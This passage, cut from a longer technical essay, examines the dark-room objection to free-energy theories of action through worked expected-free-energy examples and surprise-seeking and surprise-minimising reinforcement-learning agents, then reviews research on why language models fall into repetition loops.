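Junker and colleagues prefer a different answer, the most convincing since the 2020 exchange. They distinguish an older version of the theory, which relies on optimistic predictions, from a newer one in which an agent stores its preferred outcomes separately from its beliefs about the world. For example, an agent that prefers to see red might explore a world where everything is blue. It correctly learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. Its preference guides its choices and does not change when its beliefs do, which is what philosophers usually mean by a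 desire. Some theorists still call a preferred outcome a "prior belief", but in this literature a belief is any probability distribution over states, so the label does not determine the distribution's role.

In the Homeostatic Room, an agent of the newer type could learn everything about the room and still prefer a hillside. The smuggled-desire objection loses its force because the desires are now explicit. Sun and Firestone could reply that this concedes their point, since the theory now contains beliefs and desires like its rivals. That seems fair, and it is a reason to stop presenting the theory as one that does without desires.

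### Predictions that people hope are false

If predictions drive action, unwelcome predictions should drive it too. Sun and Firestone describe a person going out for the evening who knows from experience that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask friends to watch them. On the traditional account, they do this because they believe they will overdrink and desire not to. But if people act to make their predictions true, the prediction should lead the person to drink more, and the friends they warned should encourage them, to avoid being surprised themselves. Likewise, someone who expects a stock-market crash should help cause one, and a voter who expects their candidate to lose should canvass for the opponent.

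The theory explains well why an investor who predicts a market crash does not try to cause one. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, the predictions that directly move the body are precise ones about its own position and movement, and a prediction works as a goal only to the extent that the agent is confident of bringing the outcome about. An ordinary investor cannot crash a market, so the forecast remains a belief. The same may be true of the voter's forecast, since one canvasser rarely changes a result.

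Drinking is harder to explain, because it lies within the person's control and because repetition is supposed to make predictions more precise. Someone who has drunk too much on fifty Fridays should predict with great precision that they will do so on the next one. Sun and Firestone anticipate two replies. The first is that the person does not know their own predictions and secretly expects to stay sober, which requires an implausible degree of self-ignorance. The second is that the prediction has the form "I'll overdrink, or I'll prevent it", but then the theorist needs a rule for which alternatives to include.

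The newer version of the theory can handle the case. Its agents make a separate forecast for each plan and compare it with the outcomes they prefer. The drinker expects to drink too much with a full wallet and less with a few coins. They prefer to drink less, so they leave the money at home. Junker and colleagues give a similar example of a dieter who correctly infers that cake would satisfy some of their preferences but chooses healthier food anyway. The gloomy forecast is now useful information and is not self-fulfilling. This reply works only because the preference is separate from the forecast, so it has the same drawback as the answer to the smuggled-desire objection.

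Clinical cases also favour distinguishing beliefs from desires. Yon and colleagues cite studies of drug addiction in which people expect a substance to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. They also mention people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel urges to perform actions they believe will have no effect.

The distinction between forecasts and preferences also matters for someone who has spent a year in the Homeostatic Room. Their most accurate forecast is that they will be there tomorrow, and if that forecast determined their behaviour, they would stay. If they have a separate preference for something outside, they can expect to stay and still want to leave. Because the room meets all their bodily needs, that preference has to come from curiosity or from interests such as friendship and music. The same would be true of a system with no bodily needs, and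 if it also lacked curiosity and other interests, the theory would give it no reason to leave.

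## An artificial agent that can stay or explore

The designer of an artificial agent specifies what it prefers and how it compares plans, so anyone can work out whether it will stay in a dark room. The same cannot be done for a person in the Homeostatic Room, because nobody can say in advance how strongly curiosity or outside interests would draw them out. Free-energy theorists compare plans by expected free energy, which gives a bonus for learning. They present this bonus as a consequence of minimising surprise over a long future, although some of them have also argued that it does not follow from that.

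### Scoring a plan before carrying it out

Seth and colleagues base their reply to Sun and Firestone on the fact that actions change later observations. An agent that has to keep surprise low for a long time therefore needs to compare whole sequences of actions, and it will compare them badly if it knows little about the world. The agent does better if it accepts more prediction error for a while, because what it learns will keep later errors small.

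Expected free energy gives each plan a score that reflects this trade-off, and the plan with the lowest score is the best. The formula, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) give it in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, is in slightly simplified notation:

G(π) = E[−ln P(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here π is a plan, o is an outcome the agent might observe, and x is the hidden state of the world. E[…] is the average over the outcomes the agent predicts if it follows the plan. P(o) is the prior preference for an outcome, so the first term is the average surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences. It penalizes plans that the agent predicts will lead to outcomes it does not prefer, because those outcomes have high surprisal.

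The second term is the expected information gain. Q(x | π) is the agent's belief about the world before it sees the outcome, and Q(x | o) is its belief afterwards. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much the outcome changes the belief. The formula subtracts this term, so a plan that is expected to teach the agent a lot gets a lower score.

### The dark room in numbers

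The formula uses natural logarithms, so the scores are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In an invented example, an agent sits in a dark room. Outside, it would see snow in one possible world and grass in the other, and it gives each world a probability of 0.5. Its preferences are 0.2 each for darkness, snow and grass, and the remaining 0.4 is for outcomes it cannot reach.

If the agent stays, it is certain to see darkness, which adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats to its score, and the agent learns nothing. If it leaves, the outcome also adds 1.61 nats, whether it is snow or grass. But seeing snow raises the probability of the snowy world from 0.5 to 1, a divergence of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and seeing grass does the same for the other world. Leaving therefore scores 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92, which is lower than the 1.61 for staying, so the agent leaves.

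Suppose we raise the preference for darkness to 0.5 and lower the share of the unreachable outcomes to 0.1. Staying now scores 0.69, which is better than the 0.92 for exploring because lower scores win, so the agent stays. The two plans tie when the preference for darkness is 0.4. Under this formula, an agent will stay in a dark room if it prefers darkness strongly enough.

Unreliable observations make leaving less attractive. If fog outside makes the agent mistake snow for grass one time in ten, and grass for snow equally often, the expected gain falls from 0.69 nats to 0.37 and the score for leaving rises to 1.24. In the scheme that Millidge and colleagues describe, the agent picks a plan at random, with probabilities computed from the scores by a softmax, the function that language models also apply to their scores. An agent with a preference of 0.2 for darkness would then leave two times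 in three.

After the first trip, the agent knows which world it is in. If it is in the snowy one, it now predicts snow with certainty, so seeing snow again does not change its belief. The information term is zero and leaving now scores 1.61, the same as staying, so even a slight extra preference for darkness keeps the agent indoors for good. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, also expect information gain to fall to zero as an agent learns any deterministic world it can model well, leaving only its preferences to guide it.

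The information-gain term stays above zero if the world keeps changing. Suppose the snow outside can melt or return, with a 10% chance of a switch each day, and the agent's preference for darkness is 0.3, which gives staying a score of 1.20 nats. The agent picks the option with the lower score. One day after a trip, it is still 90% sure of what it would see, so a new trip would score 1.28 and it stays. After two days it is only 82% sure, so a trip scores 1.14 and it goes out. This agent would keep leaving its room every other day.

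People also return to things they already know well. Sun and Firestone give the examples of replaying a favourite song and rereading a cherished poem, which have little predictive benefit. In the formula, such behaviour has to come from the preference term, so the person replays the song because they prefer to hear it. That is a reasonable description, but it doesn't explain why they prefer it.

### Whether curiosity follows from minimising surprise

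In their reply, Seth and colleagues write that the information-seeking terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics and are not added to it. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* comes close to the opposite conclusion. Three of the reply's four authors wrote that paper, and the reply cites it.

Theorists usually justify expected free energy by an argument from self-consistency. An agent acts on prior beliefs about which plans it will follow. If the agent by nature minimises free energy, it can only consistently believe that it will follow plans that minimise free energy in the future. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) still relies on this argument. Millidge and colleagues object that the argument requires a settled definition of the free energy of a future observation, and that expected free energy is neither the only candidate nor the most natural one.

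Ordinary free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with its generative model. Millidge and colleagues extend this to future observations by averaging over those the agent predicts, and call the result the free energy of the future. Expected free energy has almost the same formula, but uses the agent's belief before the observation. This substitution is exactly equivalent to subtracting the expected information gain from the free energy of the future, so in their view the information term is there "by construction".

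The difference matters because the free energy of the future, like ordinary free energy, never falls below surprisal. In the snow example, with exact inference, it is 1.61 nats for both plans, the expected surprisal under the agent's preferences. The agent then has no reason to leave, and it stays if darkness has even a slight advantage. The expected free energy of leaving is 0.92 nats, which is below the expected surprisal, so minimizing it does not limit surprisal.

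Millidge and colleagues go further and say that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because information gain adds to that free energy. That seems too strong for this example, where the agent is indifferent to information. When the outcome reveals the world, the information gain adds 0.69 nats, but the other term drops to 0.92, so the total is still 1.61.

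Millidge and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. It concerns models in which time passes in steps and the agent scores each step separately, while the free-energy principle began as a theory of continuous time, where there might be a better derivation. They also mention a justification based on the steady state to which a system tends to return, but they think it relies on another quantity that also needs justifying. They do not object to using expected free energy to build agents.

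Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, tried to derive four common versions of the formula from a single definition. They considered two settings, neither fully satisfactory. In the first, all four versions follow, but nobody has yet justified the starting definition, and the agent's preferences over its observations are restricted. In the second, a justification exists, but only two of the versions follow. The cabin stove from the first section, which warms the room nine times in ten when lit, shows a similar restriction. No belief about the stove predicts a warm room more than 90% of the time, so an agent could not consistently prefer warmth with a probability of 0.99.

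So the reply's claim that curiosity follows directly from surprise minimisation does not seem to hold as stated. An agent with an information term will leave a dull room to learn about the world, but its designer has made curiosity one of its aims. A defender of the reply could point out that it mentions several possible versions of expected free energy, and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* proposes one with a clearer origin. This version measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires.

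### Maximising a probability or matching a distribution

Millidge and colleagues developed this proposal into a general distinction between what they call evidence objectives and divergence objectives. An agent with an evidence objective tries to make its outcomes as probable as possible under its preferences, while an agent with a divergence objective tries to make the distribution of its outcomes match the distribution it prefers.

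Suppose an agent's preferences give darkness a probability of 0.9 and light 0.1. An agent that maximises probability always stays in the dark, because darkness is the more probable outcome, while one that matches its preferences spends about a tenth of its time in the light. In a simulation, Millidge and colleagues gave an agent preferences shaped like two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4. Maximising produced a single sharp spike near the higher peak, and matching reproduced both curves almost exactly.

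People often match probabilities in experiments. If one option is correct 90% of the time and another 10%, many participants choose the second option about one time in ten. They are right in about 82% of trials, although they could be right in 90% by always choosing the first. Psychologists have often called this irrational. Millidge and colleagues suggest that it comes from matching a distribution, a strategy that does slightly worse in a fixed task but helps when the odds may change. They report no experiment of their own and leave open whether people use either objective consistently.

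Matching encourages curiosity because a matcher tries to keep its outcomes varied. The divergence it minimises equals the average surprisal of the outcomes under the preferences minus the entropy of the outcomes. If the agent's model has hidden states, part of this entropy is information about them, so an agent that seeks varied outcomes also tends to seek information. Maximising a probability gives an agent no such incentive. Most reinforcement-learning methods, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, derive from probability-maximising objectives and explore mainly by acting at random.

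Varied outcomes are not always informative, however. We can add a coin toss outside to the choices in the snow example. Heads and tails each have a preference of 0.2, and neither reveals anything about the world. The scores below are in nats, and lower is better.

| Objective | Stay in the dark | Leave, world unknown | Leave, world known | Leave to watch a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise probability | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
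| Expected free energy | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Match the preferences | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.92 |

The maximiser is indifferent between all four. The matcher finds the coin as attractive as the unknown world and will keep watching it, since each toss is as unpredictable as the last. An agent that minimises expected free energy ignores the coin. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* gives a version of the formula that shows why. It adds risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, to ambiguity, the unpredictability that remains when the agent knows the state of the world. The coin has a risk of 0.92 and an ambiguity of 0.69.

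Matching does not solve the dark-room problem by itself either. If an agent's preferences put all their probability on darkness, the two objectives coincide and a matching agent never leaves the room. It goes outside because its preferences are broad, and the theory has to explain where those preferences come from.

### How far ahead to look

The reply's informal argument, that accepting surprise now can reduce surprise later, does not need an information term. Suppose that an agent prefers a day in the dark with probability 0.3. It can spend one day searching the hills, which it prefers with probability 0.01. The search has an even chance of finding a sunny valley where the agent can then live, and it prefers a day there with probability 0.5. If the search fails, the agent goes back to its room. An agent that adds up plain surprisal over the next 14 days stays, because the expected total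 is 16.86 nats for staying and 16.94 for searching. If it counts 15 days, it searches, because the totals are 18.06 for staying and 17.89 for searching.

This supports Seth and colleagues on the main point, because an agent that looks far enough ahead explores for purely practical reasons. But whether it leaves depends on how many days ahead it looks. Sun and Firestone ask whether human minds are supposed to minimise expected free energy over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. In their reply, Seth and colleagues refer only to "long temporal horizons", which Sun and Firestone consider flexible enough to fit almost any result.

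The complaint applies to people, whose horizon nobody has measured, but not to simulated agents, because the modeller has to set their horizon before running the simulation. A researcher could estimate someone's horizon in one task, such as a game in which exploring early improves later results, and use it to predict their behaviour in another. If each task needed a different value, the horizon would not explain their behaviour.

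Seth and colleagues say that the theory is testable, and cite models of eye movements, the biases that agents acquire as they learn, and reward learning. Sun and Firestone reply that eye movements and the swimming of bacteria (the subject of one cited model) are important but not what the dispute is about. Both sides are right, because the models make definite predictions, but none of those predictions concerns a person in a quiet room who wants to go out and hear music.

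### Agents that seek low surprise

In *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose only reward was low surprise, using video games and simulated robots. During each round of a game, called an episode, the program keeps a statistical model of the situations the agent has met so far. The agent's reward at every step is the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the new situation, which is surprisal with the sign reversed. The program then updates the model. The agent also receives the model's current state as input, so it can learn to account for how its expectations will change.

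Calculating expected free energy requires a set of preferences, but a SMiRL agent begins each episode with none. It comes to prefer the states it has met often. Suppose that the agent can meet only darkness or light, has met darkness nine times and light once, and estimates probabilities by adding one to each count. Another dark step then has a probability of 10/12 and earns the log of that probability, −0.18 nats, while a light step earns −1.79. If nothing disturbs the room, staying in the dark earns the agent more than seeking light, and each further dark step makes the next one more rewarding.

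Berseth and colleagues saw this and chose environments they call unstable, where unexpected things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling until they fill the board. In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. Simulated humanoids slide towards a cliff, stand on a treadmill that moves backwards at one metre per second, or try to keep their footing on a pedestal while objects hit them. In these environments, an agent can keep its experience predictable only by acting skilfully. The paper gives the example of a robot that builds itself a shelter in changeable weather.

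The agents learned to do this without any reward for playing well. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly, did not lose, and matched an agent that Berseth and colleagues trained on the game's own penalty for losing. The Doom agents learned to dodge fireballs. The humanoids fell less often, and one learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge of the cliff. Two methods that reward agents for finding new or surprising situations did worse as training went on. Their Tetris agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

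Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable a game is by comparing the entropy of the situations each agent encountered with the entropy for an agent acting at random. The table gives the differences for some of the games. The last column is the sum of the other two, and a negative total means the game is unstable.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
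| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Gravitar* (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, an agent that looks for novelty finds hardly more than a random player does, because the game already produces disorder, but a careful player can remove much of that disorder. In *Berzerk*, an agent that looks for novelty finds much more than a random player does, but a careful player can remove little disorder. Berseth and colleagues expected their method, SMiRL, to do poorly on most Atari games. They warn that in static environments it "may trivially find low entropy policies", which is the dark-room problem.

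One experiment is directly relevant to the claim that agents minimising long-term surprise must explore. In the game *HauntedHouse*, enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors into a room that the enemies cannot enter. The doors change position in every episode, so the agent encounters more surprise while it looks for them and much less once it is safe. The best low-surprise strategy therefore includes a search, as Seth and colleagues would predict. But agents trained only to minimise surprise did not explore enough to reach the safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Similarly, the humanoid on the treadmill learned to walk well only with an added reward for novelty.

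An agent that already knew its environment would explore to reach less surprising states later, but an agent that is still learning may never discover that such states exist. The added bonus can work together with SMiRL's reward because the bonus measures novelty against everything the agent has met in training, while SMiRL measures surprise within a single episode.

An agent's initial expectations strongly affect its behaviour, as they did for Thornton's camera robots. When Berseth and colleagues preloaded the agent's model with a picture of a Tetris board in a box or chequerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to match. When they preloaded it with eight short recordings of walking, the humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less. They also note that including or leaving out one of the agent's senses changes what surprises it, and suggest that designers could use this to specify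 behaviour without writing a reward. Researchers have since rewarded language models for certainty (discussed in a later section), and the outcome there also depends on what the model already assigns high probability to.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the method to the practical problem of energy pricing. It added the SMiRL reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the ordinary reward of a simulated pricing agent. Throughout the simulation, energy use was more consistent than with the ordinary reward alone. Low surprise seems a more natural goal here than in the games, because grid operators want steady demand anyway.

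### Agents that seek high surprise

An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck indefinitely watching a source of randomness, such as a television showing static. This is called the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and that the problem appeared almost at once in environments with an element of chance. The first remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent only when its prediction errors shrink over time. Static then gives no reward, because the agent can't get better at predicting it.

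*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the simple version of the reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The program predicts what will follow the agent's action, and the agent's reward is the surprisal of what actually follows. Burda and colleagues did not reward the agents for game points or tell them when a game had ended, since that signal alone can teach an agent to survive. The best version, which represents the screen by the features that help infer the agent's own actions, still collected more game points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games.

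The agents avoided dying although nothing penalised it, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a half-broken wall is more complicated than a full one and so more rewarding. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works in these games because the designers arranged them to lead a person from one interesting thing to the next. Curiosity may not be rewarded in this way in an environment without such a designer. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than agents that acted at random.

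Burda and colleagues also built two three-dimensional mazes and put a television that the agent could control in one of them. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to solve the maze. The agent's control matters because the features that did best in the Atari games are supposed to leave out whatever the agent cannot influence, so they would probably filter out a screen that changed by itself. When the agent can change the channel, the static results from its own actions, and the program has to take account of it. The agent can then get reward reliably by changing the channel, without finding the exit.

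The coin toss in the earlier table is a small noisy TV. An agent with the reward of Burda and colleagues would earn 0.69 nats from every toss. It would earn the same from its first look at the unknown world and nothing from later looks. If its model already represents the toss as pure chance, an agent that minimises expected free energy gains no information from the coin and treats it like any other outcome. An agent that has not yet learned this may watch for a long time to see whether there is a pattern.

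Another remedy is to count how often the agent has visited each situation and reward it for reaching those it has rarely visited. This reliably kept agents away from noisy televisions in small grid worlds. Exact counts become impractical when nearly every situation is unique, as with camera images, so researchers have to estimate them.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) made the test harder by letting the agent carry the television through the maze and watch it at any moment. Its method rewards the agent for unusual surprises, whatever their size. Averaged over five runs of four million steps, this agent scored about 0.9 on the task, against 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity. It was the only curious agent in the comparison to beat that baseline. The improvement is moderate, and the method made the television less attractive but still left it the agent's largest source of curiosity reward.

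## A language model that repeats one sentence

In a dark room that nothing disturbs, a SMiRL agent's reward rises slightly with every dark step, because each one makes darkness more probable under its model. Language models show a similar build-up when they generate text, although their ordinary training doesn't reward it. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model the opening of a text about a lunar crater and continued it by greedy decoding. The model first produced a sentence about the crater's age. Every sentence after that was "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands".

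Loops this crude occur mostly in older models. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, described them as relatively rare in ChatGPT. But Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy*, still call repetition a persistent failure of generative models, and newer models loop in other ways, which the next section describes. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

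### How much greedy text repeats

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues trained their model on, consecutive repeated sentences account for 0.02%.

Researchers have measured repetition in greedy text in several ways. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, counted repeated n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Xu and colleagues used a model of the same design and counted repeated four-word runs and duplicate sentences in 100-word continuations. Holtzman and colleagues counted the passages from GPT-2 Large that ended in a loop, which they defined as a phrase of at least two tokens occurring at least three times in a row. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences after 50 characters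 and had Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, continue them. They then counted how often the continuations settled into a repeating cycle.

| Measure | Greedy text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-grams | 43% | 0.5% |
| Repeated four-word runs | 44.2% | 1.1% |
| Duplicate sentences | 14.5% | 0.01% |
| Passages that end in a loop | 73.7% | 0.28% |
| Openings that lead to a cycle | 82% | – |

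Wherever there is a human figure, greedy text repeats at least forty times as much.

Welleck and colleagues also found an excess of repetition before any loop had started. They gave their model human text and checked, at each position, whether its most probable next token had already occurred in the previous 128 words. It had in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the human writer's token. This comparison can't establish their conclusion that the model gives repeated words too much probability, because top choices lean towards common words, which are the most likely to have occurred already. In the tea example from the first section, even a model with perfect probabilities always has "hot" as its top choice, although people write "cold" or "ready" half of the time. Plain sampling is a fairer check, because it uses all the probabilities. In the test by Holtzman and colleagues, it produced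 loops in only 0.22% of passages, a slightly lower rate than in human text.

### The self-reinforcement effect

To find out why a loop continues once it starts, Xu and colleagues measured how repeating a sentence changes the model's probabilities. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used three sets of 1,000 sentences, one from Wikipedia articles, one from books, and one made of words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the sequence to the model and recorded the probability of each token in each copy.

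After a single repetition, the probability had risen for more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. It kept rising almost without interruption as the copies accumulated, then levelled off. The share of tokens that greedy decoding would have picked rose in the same way. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. Some of the first rise might come from having any context at all, since nothing precedes the first copy. But random words also became more probable, and they can hardly become more predictable except by copying. Holtzman and colleagues had earlier seen the same feedback in the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whether long or short, human-written or random.

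The more probable a sentence was to begin with, the faster its probability rose with repetition and the higher the level it reached. Xu and colleagues use this to explain the South Crater loop. Greedy decoding writes a probable sentence, the sentence's presence in the context makes a copy of it more probable, and each copy strengthens the effect until another copy is much more probable than any other continuation.

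Suppose a sentence has 12 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.4 the first time. The sentence then has a surprisal of 15.9 bits. If repetition raises each probability to 0.95, the next copy has a surprisal of only 0.9 bits. Under sampling, the chance of producing the whole sentence again would be 0.95^12, or 54%, and the chance of ten further copies in a row would be about 0.2%. At a probability of 0.99 per token, the chance of ten further copies would be about 30%. Sampling therefore breaks most loops early, but it is less likely to break a loop once repetition has raised the token probabilities close to 1.

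Xu and colleagues regard the effect as a shortcut that the model has learned, and contrast it with human writers, who avoid repeating a sentence because it gives no new information. Writers do avoid this, but a language model learns to predict text, as a reader might. Suppose that one document in a million consists of a single sentence repeated over and over, and that in all other documents each sentence has a 0.02% chance of being followed by a copy of itself. A reader who has seen a sentence once should give an immediate repeat a probability of about 0.02%. After one repeat, the probability rises to 0.5%, and after two it rises to 96%, because by then the document is almost certainly one of the repetitive ones. Good prediction therefore requires some self-reinforcement. It becomes a problem when the model generates text and treats its own output as a document that someone else wrote.

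### Why the most probable text is untypical

The first section used a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to show that the most probable sequence rarely occurs. The same is true of a coin that lands heads only 60% of the time. Each head then has a surprisal of 0.737 bits and each tail 1.322 bits, so a run of 100 heads has a surprisal of 73.7 bits, while a typical run, with 60 heads and 40 tails, has about 97.1 bits. The run of 100 heads is therefore about 11 million times as probable as any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ different runs have exactly 60 heads, and together they account for 8% of all attempts, while 100 heads would come up about once in 1.5 × 10²² attempts.

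Greedy decoding applied to this coin outputs "heads" every time. This happens without self-reinforcement, since the coin has no memory and the hundredth head has the same surprisal as the first. A language model's predictions depend on the text so far, and in a loop each further copy of the sentence has lower surprisal than the last. A later section discusses whether a model in that state resembles a person in a dark room.

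GPT-2 still produces poor text when the search for probable continuations is more thorough than greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. With 16 partial texts, it found continuations slightly more probable than the greedy ones, but 29% of them still ended in loops. With 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to end the text immediately after the opening it was given. This fits the coin example, where every additional toss adds surprisal, so the least surprising sequence is the one that stops at once.

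Citing the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text avoids maximum probability because people try not to state the obvious. If every word were as predictable as possible, there would be little point in writing it. They therefore doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem. Later evidence partly supports them. In Li and colleagues' tests of the OPT models, repetition in greedy text fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters. Further increases in size brought less and less improvement, and the version with 66 billion parameters still repeated a lot.

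### Copying from the context

The coin example explains why a decoder that maximises probability writes dull text, but not why a copied sentence becomes so probable. One explanation involves attention heads, components found in most current language models that use earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. They help a model pick up patterns from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. They could also keep a loop going, because in a loop the current token always has an earlier occurrence.

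The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises recent work on this idea. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the induction heads come to dominate the scores for the next token, and the entropy of the prediction collapses. Other researchers have identified individual neurons that respond to repetition. According to the survey, these neurons often sit downstream of the induction heads and amplify their copying signal.

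The experiment by Mahaut and Franzon suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. They compared two kinds of prompt that lead Pythia to the same repeated text. One was a natural opening with no repetition, after which the model had started to loop. The other already contained the looping phrase twice. With natural openings, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the first cycle. When the prompt already contained the phrase, the probability started much lower and then rose steeply. Some of this difference arises because Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural openings that led to loops.

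Mahaut and Franzon also measured how strongly each attention head favoured the token that continued the cycle over the most probable token that would break it. Two heads favoured the continuing token with both kinds of prompt. With natural openings, these heads reached their full strength only at the second cycle, when the context contained two copies of the phrase. Before that, many heads each contributed a little to the repetition. When the prompt already contained the phrase, a few heads worked against the repetition, more strongly with each cycle. Mahaut and Franzon take this as evidence for two mechanisms, a diffuse tendency that starts the loop and copying heads that add to it once there is something to copy.

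The diffuse tendency may be related to uncertainty. Mahaut and Franzon cite work by Ivgi and colleagues, who found that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue, for instance when recalling facts. Larger and more extensively trained models tend to invent facts instead.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for features inside language models that cause repetition. To find the layers most involved, they gave the models phrases such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson". They studied those layers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then amplified individual features and checked whether the model's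 text became repetitive. They found repetition features in the middle and final layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Amplifying these features increased repetition, whereas amplifying ordinary features by the same amount did not. But Yao and colleagues had selected the features by this criterion, so we learn little from the increase. The drop in repetition when they switched the features off is more informative, and they report no loss in the models' general performance. This shows that the features help to produce repetition, but not how the models came to have them.

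### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues looked for the origin of repetition in the text that models learn from. They sorted the text in each of five collections by how often pairs of consecutive words recurred, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output. They also repeated word pairs more than ten times as often as their training text did. Much of the repetition in the training text was sensible. An encyclopedia article about military ranks, for example, has to use the word "generals" many times.

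Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further. At first, 48% of the word pairs in the text it generated with greedy decoding were repeats. After training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which 5.5% of pairs were repeats, the figure fell to 15%. After training on instructions they had built from Wikipedia text, in which 10.3% of pairs were repeats, it rose to 54%. The two sets surely differ in subject and style too, so this comparison can't show that repetition in the training data caused the difference.

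Li and colleagues tested a method they call repetition dropout, which randomly hides some repeated phrases from the attention mechanism during training. The model has to predict the next word without them, while the rest of the training text stays the same. Models trained this way repeated themselves much less. Li and colleagues argue that repetition in the data is the more fundamental cause, and that competing remedies work because they all penalise it in some way.

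The result is strong evidence that what a model learns from repeated text matters. But hiding repeated phrases from the attention mechanism also deprives the model of practice in copying, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the copying heads. The two explanations seem compatible, since repetitive text would teach a network to copy and the heads would be the part that learned to. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, cites a finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that fits this account. They found that how often word pairs repeat in the training text governs whether induction heads form at all.

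### Simple patterns first

A third explanation is that models learn to repeat tokens before they learn to predict new ones. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on only 1,000 passages to observe the whole process. Early in training, the model's top prediction at about 90% of positions was a token that had already occurred in the passage. It learned only gradually to predict new tokens where the human text had them.

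Developers usually stop training when the loss on unseen text stops falling, because after that point the model begins to memorise. In this experiment, the loss stopped falling at about step 1,500, when the model still predicted far more repeated tokens than the text contained. Further training brought the repetition rate closer to that of human text, but the continuations no longer fitted their openings. Guan and Huang conclude that models learn simple repetitive patterns first, and that these patterns dominate the output of a model that has not learned enough else. They do not explain why models learn in this order, and they warn that the result may not hold for much larger models.

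Guan and Huang then asked why the repetition takes the form of whole sentences. The model used up to about 160 tokens of context when it predicted a repeated token, but only about 50 when it predicted a new one. Over longer distances, it had mainly learned how text repeats itself. They tested this by training models on three versions of Wikitext-103 and counting how many greedy continuations ended in loops. The model trained on the original text looped in 60% of cases. The model trained on passages of 30 unrelated sentences, which could teach it nothing about how one sentence leads to another, looped in 96%. The model trained on text whose neighbouring sentences were unrelated and also shared almost no words looped in 1.7%.

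Guan and Huang see this as support for their account, but the data explanation predicts the same results. The passages of unrelated sentences contained more repeated words than the original text (32% against 12.5%), and the passages with the fewest shared words produced the fewest loops.

### Comparing finished models

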